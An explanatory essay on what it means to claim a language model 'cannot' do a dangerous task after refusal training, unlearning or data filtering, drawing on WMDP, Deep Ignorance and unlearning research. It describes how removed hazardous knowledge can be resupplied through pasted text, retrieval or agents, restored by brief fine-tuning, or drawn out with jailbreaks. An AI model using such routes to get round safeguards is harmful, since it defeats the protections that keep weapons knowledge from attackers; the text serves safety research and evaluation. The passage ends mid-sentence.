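# What a Capability Removal Claim Means When Context Can Resupply the Knowledge

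## Weights, context and what it means to remove a capability

A large language model is a computer program that writes text after training on a very large collection of documents. Some developers state that their model lacks a dangerous capability because they took the knowledge out of it or kept the knowledge from getting in. Such a statement is a removal claim, and a harmless example shows why it is hard to word. Suppose a developer deletes every text about a certain enzyme from the training documents and trains a model on the rest. A user asks which metal the enzyme needs to work, and the model answers wrongly. The user then pastes in the abstract of a paper on the enzyme, asks again, and gets the right answer. Nothing inside the model changed between the two attempts, so it is unclear whether the developer can truthfully say that the model "cannot" answer the question.

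O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with weapons-related biology in place of the enzyme. They trained several language models of identical design from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). One model got the full text, and others got the text with the worrying biology filtered out. A separate AI model then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In a closed-book test, where the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, the filtered models did little better than chance. In the open-book version, with the abstract placed in the prompt, they came close to the unfiltered model. A plain-language article, also called *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the work, compares the open-book test to a search tool that always finds exactly the right page,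 though real searches are less reliable.

### Weights and context

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns what it reads into what it writes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes the weights as capturing what a model has learned. A developer cannot search several billion numbers for knowledge of a particular enzyme and confirm that it is missing, so claims about what the weights contain rest mostly on how the model behaves in tests.

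The context is everything the model reads while it answers: the user's prompt, any documents pasted into it, search results, and the earlier turns of the conversation. It is temporary and does not change the weights, but models can still pick up a task or a fact from it, which is called in-context learning. A few examples may be enough. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions before the one the model had to answer.

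Software can also add knowledge to the context without a person pasting it in. In retrieval, it looks up relevant passages in a database or on the web and adds them before the model answers. With a search tool, the model writes the query itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks in several steps and act on its environment, for instance on the web, with little or no human oversight. An agent that lacks a fact can look it up, perhaps without the user noticing it was missing. These are all forms of resupply, in which the context gives the model knowledge that its weights lost or never had.

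Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. O'Brien and colleagues spent about 17 hours on two high-end chips fine-tuning their models on biology papers, and the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. Pasting an abstract takes seconds, but the comparison is a little unfair because the abstract contained the answer to the one question being asked, while the fine-tuning had to cover a whole field.

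How the developer releases the model determines who can do any of this. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and modify them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that this release cannot be undone, whereas a closed model can be opened later. A closed model stays on the provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, where the provider can monitor inputs and outputs. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider therefore has some control over the context as well as the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could let a filtered model consult a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted user is asking.

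### Knowledge, skill and propensity

The word "capability" covers knowledge, skill and propensity, and in the enzyme case a model can have some of these without the others. Knowledge is having the facts, here the name of the metal. Skill is being able to use them, for example by finding the relevant sentence in an abstract and working out what follows from it. Propensity is being willing to do so when someone asks. A tester who sees only an unanswered question may not be able to tell which of the three is missing.

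The abstract supplied only knowledge, which was enough because the model could already read a scientific text and had not been trained to withhold an answer. Conversely, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) caution in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model with plenty of hazardous knowledge may still lack the reasoning ability to combine it into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

Developers mostly base removal claims on refusal training, unlearning or data filtering.

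Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get past the refusal) may still draw it out.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, called the forget set. It aims to remove the knowledge itself, although researchers dispute how much it removes.

Data filtering removes the material from the training documents, so the model never learns it. A developer has to decide on filtering before the main training run, which is the expensive part.

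O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well for removing knowledge but poorly for changing a model's propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can remove. Toxic language and willingness to comply with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, and other teams that filtered harmful text from their training data sometimes produced models that were less robust to certain attacks. This conjecture fits the results from both kinds of filtering.

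Filtering also leaves intact the skill that matters most here, which is the ability to read a passage and answer questions from it. Developers want to keep this skill because much of what people use these models for depends on it. A model that can do this with a cookery article can very likely do it with a biology abstract.

### Why developers want to say "cannot"

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. The decision to release a model can depend on the result. One success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough or used the wrong methods. Much therefore depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current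 tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and results may depend heavily on the tools and memory a model has during the test. Developers including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models.

A removal claim addresses this worry by attributing the failed test to missing knowledge, which implies that the model should keep failing when more skilled people try. Refusals don't offer that assurance. The Singapore document cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Li and colleagues argue that jailbreaking an unlearned model doesn't help an attacker, since the hazardous knowledge is no longer there to extract, and EleutherAI makes the same case for filtering. Removal is even more attractive for open-weight models, because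 users can fine-tune a refusal away.

But the argument depends on an unstated assumption that the knowledge could come only from the weights. Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge from their unlearned models with an automated jailbreak, probes of the models' internal processing and further training, but they did not try giving the models the missing text.

### What WMDP measures

Much of the published evidence on removal uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, built by Li and colleagues. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions; the public dataset now has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which uses it. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the split as about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity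 and 408 on chemistry.

The questions are a proxy, as the name indicates, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore kept to knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, lies close to it or forms one component of it. To check the proxy, they used 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions track something more sensitive, but the private set has the same multiple-choice format and presumably the same faults.

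Li and colleagues list several of those faults themselves. A model may have memorised an answer from a paper in its training data without understanding the subject. A multiple-choice score does not show whether the model would give useful and timely help to someone planning an attack, and a fixed set of questions goes out of date. They consider a low score more informative than a high one, because a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help. But they warn that relying on WMDP alone may give "a false sense of model safety".

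Some of the questions are also easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, 32% of the total, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped those to make a harder subset of 868. The cybersecurity part has a similar problem. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of a question about the purpose of a setting called "max_len" in a software-testing tool, where the correct answer is that it sets a maximum length.

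Guessing distorts the evidence for a removal claim. On the full biology set, the most heavily filtered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study scored 40%, against 53% for the unfiltered one. Always choosing the longest answer would score more than 40%, so the filtered model's result doesn't show that it kept much hazardous knowledge.

| Biology questions | Unfiltered model | Most heavily filtered model |
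|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 40% |
| Guessable without the question | 73% | 49% |
| Harder subset | 43% | 35% |

The drop was also much larger on the guessable questions than on the rest, so more than half of the overall drop came from questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Perhaps filtering had removed the familiarity with biological vocabulary that makes the options guessable. Whatever the reason, WMDP is a rough measure, and anyone who quotes a WMDP score ought to say which subset of questions it covers.

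WMDP is also limited because researchers normally run it closed-book, which better questions would not fix. Even a score of exactly 25% is evidence about the weights and doesn't show what the model would do with a paper in its context.

The claim that the enzyme model "cannot" answer is true if it covers only the weights, but that is little help to someone deciding whether to connect the model to a search engine. If the claim has to hold whatever the user pastes in, hardly any removal claim can be true, because the user could paste in the answer and the model would only have to copy it. One option is for developers to specify what the context may contain whenever they say a model "cannot" answer.

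## Choosing what the claim asserts

A developer who has specified what the context may contain still has to decide what "the model cannot do T" means, where T is some task. The claim could be about the weights, the model's answers, the people who use those answers, or the model's ability to think about the subject at all. The developer may have excellent evidence for one of these and none for the others.

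| Claim | What "the model cannot do T" means | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | The weights carry no trace of the removed material | A detectable difference from models trained without the material |
| Failure | The model fails T in every context of a stated class | One context in the class where the model succeeds |
| No help | The model gives a stated attacker no meaningful help with T | Such an attacker getting further with the model than without it |
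| No reasoning | The model cannot reason about the topic even when it has the facts | A correct inference from a text the model has just read |

### No trace in the weights

The no-trace claim has a standard mathematical definition, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces to the European Union's data-protection rules. These rules let people ask a company to delete their personal data. If the company has already trained a model on the data, the surest remedy is to retrain from scratch without it. This is often too expensive for a large model, so researchers looked for cheaper methods with an equivalent result.

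Call the full training data D, the forget set F and everything else R. Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which the documents come up, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Train(R) therefore stands for a range of possible models, each with some probability. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call an unlearning method exact if, for every choice of D and F,

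> the distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = the distribution of Train(R).

*Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) defines the same idea in terms of an adversary who holds the weights. Under its definition, unlearning is exact if even this adversary cannot tell the unlearned model from one retrained without the forget set.

A looser version allows a small difference, set by two numbers, ε and δ. For any collection of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that collection may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the factor is about 1.105, so a test that flags 10% of retrained models can flag at most about 11% of unlearned ones. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report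 on a research competition, the only known way to achieve this with neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that even for the looser version, most researchers rely on experiments rather than proofs.

Data filtering meets the exact standard automatically for whatever the filter removes, because the filtered model is the model trained on R.

The best argument for the no-trace claim is that it concerns something the developer controls. Developers choose the training documents, but they cannot foresee everything users will type, and with an open-weight model they cannot monitor it. An attacker who wants the knowledge back in the weights has to train the model further. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared how much text this training takes. In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing a filter that removed individual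 tokens took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP. Undoing a filter that removed whole documents took 1.5 times as much as undoing RMU.

However, the definition covers a set of documents, and most safety claims are about a topic. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the gap with CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data included no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs in which the character appears. If the forget set is the unlicensed pictures, they had no influence on CommonCanvas, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. A larger forget set would help, but it is hard to know how much to include. To keep a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer might end up deleting comic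 books, spiders and the colours red and blue from the training data.

Failing at T doesn't establish the no-trace claim either. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse every question in the collection and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. They also point out that a score can be too low. A model retrained without the solutions would often give a partly correct answer from what it learned elsewhere, so a model that refuses everything doesn't match it. They regard WMDP as a measure of suppression because the benchmark doesn't identify any training data to delete.

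### Tigers, zebras and resupply

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model may still succeed at tasks that depend on the unlearned material, even when the unlearning is perfect and leaves no trace of that material in the model.

Knowledge can be divided into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which a model can derive from axioms. In one example, the six axioms are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger. Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

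Now suppose the developer forbids the model to reason about tigers and unlearns the concept exactly. The six axioms are all still there, because the model needs them for other things. If the developer also removed "big" and "striped", the model could no longer reason about zebras, which are permitted. A user can then write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model has everything it needs to reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, and they apply the word both to knowledge that a developer removed and to knowledge the model never learned. They summarise it in a relation:

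> M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

M is the original model, M′ is the model after unlearning, and X is the forbidden knowledge. With X in its context, M′ gives roughly the answers M would have given.

By definition, unlearning can at best produce a model equivalent to one that never saw anything about tigers, and even that model can read a definition of a tiger in the user's prompt. So a developer can prove the no-trace claim and still be wrong to claim that the model will fail across a class of contexts, if that class includes contexts that define a tiger.

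The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, but how closely the two sides of the relation match is an empirical question. O'Brien and colleagues found in their open-book test that the match can be close for filtered models. The tiger example also makes resupply look easier than it sometimes is. One sentence is enough there because all the axioms survive, and a model that lacked some of them would need a longer explanation.

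A model can infer the missing fact even from context that doesn't contain it. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records but with the records of many similar people. When a user types in that person's address and demographic details, the model infers something sensitive about the person's health that neither the prompt nor the training data stated.

Researchers who work on unlearning for privacy can fairly reply that they never promised a model would be unable to give the information. Yoon and colleagues write that machine unlearning is not "a promise to never produce an answer", and argue that a correctly unlearned model ought to give the answer if the same information appears in data the company may lawfully use. A person who had a company delete their records may also later paste those records into a prompt and want help with them. *Forget to Know, Remember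 to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) treats this as something an unlearned model should be able to do. Shumailov and colleagues accept the privacy researchers' point and exclude privacy from their own argument.

The reply works as a defence of exact unlearning, though it slightly oversimplifies privacy law, which sometimes regulates outputs. Bogen and colleagues recount that in 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to suppress certain search results on request, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The reply also weakens safety claims, because a developer who cites exact unlearning as proof that a model cannot help build a weapon is relying on a guarantee designed for another purpose.

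### Failure in a stated class of contexts

The failure claim sets aside where the knowledge is and concerns only how well the model does. Let C be a class of contexts, and let s(c) be the model's success rate on T when its context is c. The claim is then

> s(c) ≤ t for every context c in C,

where t is a threshold fixed in advance. On a four-option test, t might be a little above the 25% that guessing earns.

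Someone deciding whether to connect a model to a search engine needs this claim more than the others. One context in C with a success rate above t refutes it, so testers should look at the highest success rate they find rather than the average, which can be below t even when one context exceeds it.

A claim about a class of contexts C implies the same claim about any smaller class B inside it. If the model's success rate is at most t in every context in C, it is at most t in every context in B. The reverse doesn't hold, because the success rate might exceed t in a context that belongs to C but not to B. A closed-book test covers only the bare question, so it supports about the weakest failure claim a developer could make.

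A model that fails with each of two documents separately may still succeed when given both, as the inference about the person's health suggests. Testing documents one at a time doesn't cover a user who pastes in two, so the developer should state whether C includes combinations.

At the other extreme, if C contains every possible context, some of those contexts include the answer, and any model that can read will copy it. The claim is then false whether the model lost the knowledge or kept it, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

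An example shows how much the choice of context class matters. Suppose T is answering four-option questions about the enzyme from the earlier example and its chemical relatives. The table gives made-up figures for each model's highest success rate in three classes of context, each of which includes the ones above it.

| Contexts allowed (invented figures) | Original model | After removal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
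| The question alone | 80% | 27% | 53 points |
| Also a textbook chapter that doesn't state the answer | 86% | 55% | 31 points |
| Also a paper that states the answer | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

With a threshold of 30%, the failure claim is true for the question alone and false for the two larger classes. Raising the threshold to 60% makes it true for textbook chapters as well, though "cannot" then overstates the failure of a model that gets more than half the questions right. Averages could also mislead. If the developer tried ten chapters, and nine left the model at 27% while one raised it to 55%, the average would be 29.8%, which is under the 30% threshold even though the one chapter makes the claim false.

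The bottom row provides almost no evidence about the removal, because both models are copying the answer. This matters for relative claims, which compare the model with the original instead of a fixed threshold. Suppose the developer claims that removal lowered the model's best score by at least 30 points. That is true for the question alone and for textbook chapters, but false once C includes papers that state the answer. The copying objection therefore defeats a relative claim about all contexts, but not one that excludes contexts containing the answer.

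A gap between the original and modified models' best scores over a large class of contexts doesn't guarantee a gap over a smaller class, because the original model's lead might depend on a context that the smaller class leaves out. A developer making a relative claim therefore has to report the gap for each class separately.

### No meaningful help for a stated attacker

People worry about dangerous capabilities because of what someone might do with them, and the no-help claim addresses this directly. It also remains true when the model merely copies. If an attacker pastes in complete instructions and gets them back, the model has technically succeeded at T, but the attacker has gained nothing.

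Official documents sometimes describe the danger this way. Bogen and colleagues quote a past US executive order about models that pose serious risks by, for example, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order names a type of attacker and roughly how much help is too much, though "substantially" can be interpreted in many ways.

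A claim of this kind is about a person using the model. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish it from a claim about the model itself. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malicious software using a model that can't write it on its own.

Either the failure claim or the no-help claim can therefore be true while the other is false. A model that fails T may still help someone who wants to do T, for example by translating a paper or explaining a statistical method, and Bogen and colleagues point out that harmless-looking outputs can serve harmful ends. An expert who could do T faster alone may get no help from a model that succeeds at it.

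The weakness of the no-help claim is that it depends heavily on the attacker. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that an unlearning method's security guarantee is only as strong as the class of attacker it was tested against. It recommends testing against attackers who know which unlearning procedure the developer used and adapt to it, because any competent attacker would soon get past a fixed list of prompts. The claim can also become false without any change to the model, because it depends on uplift, the difference the model makes to someone who already has other resources, and those resources keep changing.

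### No reasoning even with the facts

Shumailov and colleagues conclude from the tiger example that developers who want to forbid a topic would need to limit the model's reasoning about it, whatever the prompt contains. The claim that a model's reasoning has been limited in this way is the no-reasoning claim. It has the form of a failure claim that covers even prompts that contain informative texts, but it concerns a skill rather than knowledge, so deleting documents does little to make it true.

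The claim that a model can't use the knowledge even when the context supplies it is most appealing for open-weight models, because only a limit inside the weights stays with every copy. Such a limit is plausible. O'Brien and colleagues released a version of their filtered model with circuit breaking added (training that scrambles the model's internal processing when it handles a chosen topic), which they report is more resistant to attacks through the context. Some unlearning methods have a similar effect by accident. Peng and colleagues tested six of them on invented author biographies and found that all six weakened the models' use of text in the prompt. After unlearning with RMU, answers scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the prompt included the relevant passage. Peng and colleagues treat this as a defect and propose a fix.

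The tiger example also shows the drawback. A model that cannot reason about big striped cats may have trouble with zebras, and one that fails when given a biology abstract is of little use to a medical student. The developer would also have to show that the model fails however the topic is described, even when the description never names it.

### What counts as having a capability

People disagree about what it means for a model to be capable of something, and the disagreement affects whether a removal claim is true. The discussion so far has assumed that they agree.

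The philosophers Harding and Sharadin begin with the definition they think most machine-learning researchers use. A model can do T if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does T. They identify the model with its weights and architecture (the fixed design of the network), and they count the prompt as a background condition. They compare the prompt to the lighting in a room where an expert is judging whether a vase is a forgery. Bad light may spoil the expert's performance, but it doesn't take away the ability. On this definition, "the model cannot do T" means that the model fails in all conditions, and so with every prompt. Pasting the answer into the prompt refutes this failure claim.

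Their own definition avoids this result by counting only outputs that are best explained as attempts at T. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. If the user changes 23 to 24, the model still answers 57, whereas a model that was adding would answer 58. Harding and Sharadin use the requirement to rule out what they call gerrymandered conditions, such as a prompt that lets the model succeed by repeating what the user has told it. Developers therefore have a principled reason to exclude from C any context that states the answer, which might otherwise look like a convenient exception.

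The tiger prompt passes the same check. A model that reads the definition and then sorts animals correctly is doing the task. It is sensitive to the right details, since its answer changes if the animal loses its stripes. Harding and Sharadin hold that a capability belongs to the model and stays the same across prompts. It seems to follow that the model had the capability before anyone supplied the definition. Exact unlearning would then have removed some knowledge but no capability.

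*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instead takes the AI system as its unit of analysis. The system includes the weights, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and any retrieval database. They write that a model may be unable to carry out cyberattacks, while a system with the manual for attack software in its system prompt can. On their account, the manual creates a capability. On Harding and Sharadin's, it seems more like a condition that helps the model use a capability it already has. Both accounts can be consistent with the same test results and still differ on whether "the model cannot do this" was true before the manual was added.

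Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish capabilities by the system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities available to it, such as internet access. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with its current affordances. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more, starting from its current situation. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Adding them is not a contextual capability, but it is a reachable one, because the model could find a calculator online.

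A model that lacks the removed knowledge but has a browser is in the same position, since it could find the paper. A failure claim about that model should therefore include in C anything the model can fetch. It is less clear whether, under the framework, such a model has the capability in the absolute sense. According to Sharkey and colleagues, new affordances leave absolute capabilities unchanged, while a new prompt or database changes them. A paper that the model finds online would then reveal a capability it already had, while the same paper in the system prompt would give it a new one. This distinction is awkward for a removal claim because the model reads the same words either way.

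Failed tests can never conclusively show that a capability is absent, so Sharkey and colleagues hope that research into models' internal workings will eventually do better. They suggest that researchers who could see that a system had no knowledge of dangerous pathogens could predict that it would be unable to explain how to make a bioweapon. But finding no trace of the knowledge would justify predicting failure only as long as nobody supplies that knowledge to the system.

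Harding and Sharadin concede that what counts as part of the model is largely a matter of convention, and they suggest including anything that stays fixed across all evaluations. A developer can avoid much of the dispute by stating exactly what the claim covers. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) does this for an image-search model with a detachable component that holds the removed capability. Its guarantee applies to the released model without the component, and the paper states that, by design, anyone with both parts can restore the capability.

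The no-reasoning claim fits Harding and Sharadin's definition badly. To evaluate a model, they would discard any output that isn't an attempt at T and judge the model on the rest. After unlearning with RMU, one of the models that Peng and colleagues tested answered a question with a string of repeated syllables, which is hardly an attempt at T. If all of a model's outputs are like that, nothing remains to judge. Harding and Sharadin recognise a similar problem with a model trained to always refuse, since it seems natural to say that such a model has lost the ability. They suggest a possible amendment, which would require that some action realistically open to the model would lead to success. A model that produces only gibberish on a topic has no such action, so the amendment would let the developer say "cannot".

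They also separate a generic ability from one specific to a deployment. If a filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its generic ability, but the deployed system lacks it. A provider that hosts a closed model can control almost everything except the user's prompt, which it can screen, so it may be able to defend a failure claim about its service that would be false of the weights alone. With an open-weight model, users set every condition, and the only limit on C is which texts they can find.

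## What refusal training, unlearning and data filtering each change

The removal method strongly affects which of these claims a developer can defend. A model trained to refuse questions about a topic, one that has unlearned the topic and one that never saw it may all get the same score on a closed-book test. But they differ in what is left in their weights, and the difference becomes apparent when someone pastes a document into the prompt or fine-tunes the model.

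Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Data filtering happens before pretraining, while refusal training and unlearning happen after it. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model its capabilities almost indiscriminately and that post-training mostly makes them usable. If they are right, a developer who waits until after pretraining has to counter capabilities the model already has.

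### Refusal training

In the simplest version of refusal training, the developer pairs requests that the model should decline with refusals and trains the model on the pairs. The training set also contains ordinary requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't decline everything. Rathi and Radford did this on a small scale with medicine as the forbidden topic. Their models learned to give one-sentence refusals to common health questions and normal answers to other requests. Large developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

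Refusal training depends on whether the model declines, regardless of whether it still has the facts, so there is little pressure to change the weights that store them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 indicates how much capability remains after refusal training. The released Opus 4 responded harmlessly to more than 98% of requests that clearly broke the company's rules. Anthropic also tested "helpful-only" versions, which were not trained to decline harmful requests. In one trial, small groups spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, although everyone made critical errors. In a separate virology exercise, the versions with full safety training did better than the helpful-only ones, so that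 training had evidently not removed the skill.

A developer who relies on refusal training therefore can't make the no-trace claim. The failure claim may be true if its class of contexts excludes jailbreaks, and the no-help claim may be true for an attacker who has no jailbreak. Both claims are fragile for an open-weight model, because the attacker can train the refusals away.

But refusal training has an advantage when the context supplies the knowledge. The model's refusal depends on what the user is asking for, so it can still decline a dangerous request when the user attaches a paper containing the relevant facts. A model that merely lacks those facts has no such basis for declining. Anthropic doesn't treat refusals as enough on their own, however. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes training models to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons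 as part of the baseline protections that covered all the company's earlier models. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that screen what users type and what the main model writes.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning methods mostly reverse or redirect ordinary training, which works by reducing a quantity called the loss. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, the loss is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

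Gradient ascent takes the same step in the opposite direction on the forget set, so the loss rises and the model becomes less likely to produce the material. But the loss, −log p, has no upper limit. Halving p always adds about 0.69 to it, whether p starts at a half or at a billionth. The method therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, which damages other abilities.

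Developers usually add a second term to limit the damage:

> total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises if the model gets worse on everything else. The number λ sets the balance between the two losses. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the retain loss, ordinary training on text the model should keep and a penalty for making different predictions from the original model.

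Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget loss instead. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse response. NPO has only the worse half of each pair and treats every text in the forget set as a response to avoid. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to such a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

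> NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. As the text becomes less probable, r and the loss both approach zero, so there is a limit to what the training can gain. A little calculus shows that each NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β set to 1, the multiplier starts at 1. It drops to about 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. The training more or less stops by itself.

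RMU works on the model's internal processing. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a representation. RMU picks a random list, u, and trains the model so that any passage from the forget set produces something close to it, while other text produces the same representation as before:

> RMU loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖².

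Here h is the representation in the model being trained, h₀ is the representation in the original model, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The setting c controls how far training moves the representations of the forget text, and α controls how strictly it keeps the representations of other text in place. After RMU, the later layers receive much the same noise whichever virus the passage is about.

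### Why fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Gradient ascent and NPO only require the model to give certain texts a low probability, and RMU only requires one layer to produce the wrong activations. None of these losses requires the model to lose the information, so training may satisfy them with a small change to the model.

Suppose the enzyme model from the earlier example gives zinc a score of 5 and iron a score of 3, and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way. Zinc, the right answer, gets about 88%. If unlearning lowers zinc's score by 4 at the last step, its probability drops to about 12% and the model answers iron. The model's earlier computation is unchanged, and a small adjustment in the other direction restores the right answer. Xu and colleagues explain many of their results this way, arguing that small changes near the output can ruin a test score while leaving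 the internal representations largely intact.

In one experiment, researchers tried to make a model with 6 billion weights unlearn a collection of scientific abstracts and program code. Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model lowered its accuracy on this material from 78.9% to 66.2% at the strongest setting. Accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell by about as much, from 65.5% to 52.7%. One round of fine-tuning on the material it was supposed to forget then raised accuracy on that material back to about 77%.

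This kind of recovery is ambiguous on its own, because a model that had really lost the material would also learn something from seeing it again. Xu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned on text from the same field that wasn't in the forget set, and on unrelated text. Recovery still happened, but more slowly. A model can't learn the missing facts from unrelated text, so facts that come back this way were presumably still in the weights.

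Xu and colleagues classify each outcome by whether unlearning also harmed the material to be kept, and by whether brief fine-tuning could reverse it. Some models that had unlearned several sets of documents in sequence lost almost all their accuracy, both on the forget set and on everything else, but still recovered fully. A model that produces nonsense on a topic may therefore still contain the knowledge. Harsher settings made the loss permanent but also permanently damaged other abilities. Developers want to permanently remove the forget set without losing anything else, and the researchers found only one case that seemed to achieve this.

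Prompting, by contrast, didn't help a model recover once it had collapsed in this way, whether the prompt contained five examples from the forget set or a jailbreak. Xu and colleagues reason that these methods leave the weights almost unchanged and so can't repair the representations. A developer who tested only prompts might conclude that the knowledge was gone. The collapsed models had also lost the abilities that make a model worth releasing, so collapse is hardly a defence against resupply.

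Rathi and Radford saw something similar with RMU. Before any fine-tuning, their RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than their filtered models, which would normally suggest that it had less medical knowledge. When they fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the RMU model's loss dropped steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. The RMU model caught up with an ordinary model before the filtered models did, and RMU became less robust relative to filtering as the models got larger.

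Developers can check the no-trace claim by comparing how quickly the unlearned model and a model that never saw the material learn it. If unlearning left no trace, the two should learn it at about the same speed. An unlearned model that learns it much faster has kept something. Matching speeds aren't conclusive, since a trace might help with some other task, but this comparison is a stricter test of the method than checking for a low test score.

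Unlearning, as developers now practise it, mostly supports the claim that a model fails at a task when the prompt doesn't supply the knowledge and attackers can't fine-tune the model. That claim may be useful for a closed model, but unlearning is a weak basis for saying that an open-weight model "cannot" do the task.

### How data filtering works

Data filtering leaves none of the targeted knowledge in the model to recover, at least in principle, because the developer runs a classifier over the training documents and discards the ones it flags.

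*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to filter information about CBRN weapons out of pretraining data. The researchers compared several classifiers, from a simple search for the names of dangerous substances to a large language model with written instructions. They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had a language model write harmful ones by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions. The large model did best, but a small fine-tuned model did almost as well and used little enough compute to scan all the pretraining data.

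The classifiers' performance on these artificial documents was a poor guide to how well they would filter real training data. When Chen and colleagues used the two best classifiers in sequence, the filtered model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They used only the small classifier, and trained pairs of models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered collections of equal size.

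At their chosen threshold, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they report as a 33% reduction. Both descriptions are correct. Because guessing alone would earn 25%, Chen and colleagues count only the part of each score above that:

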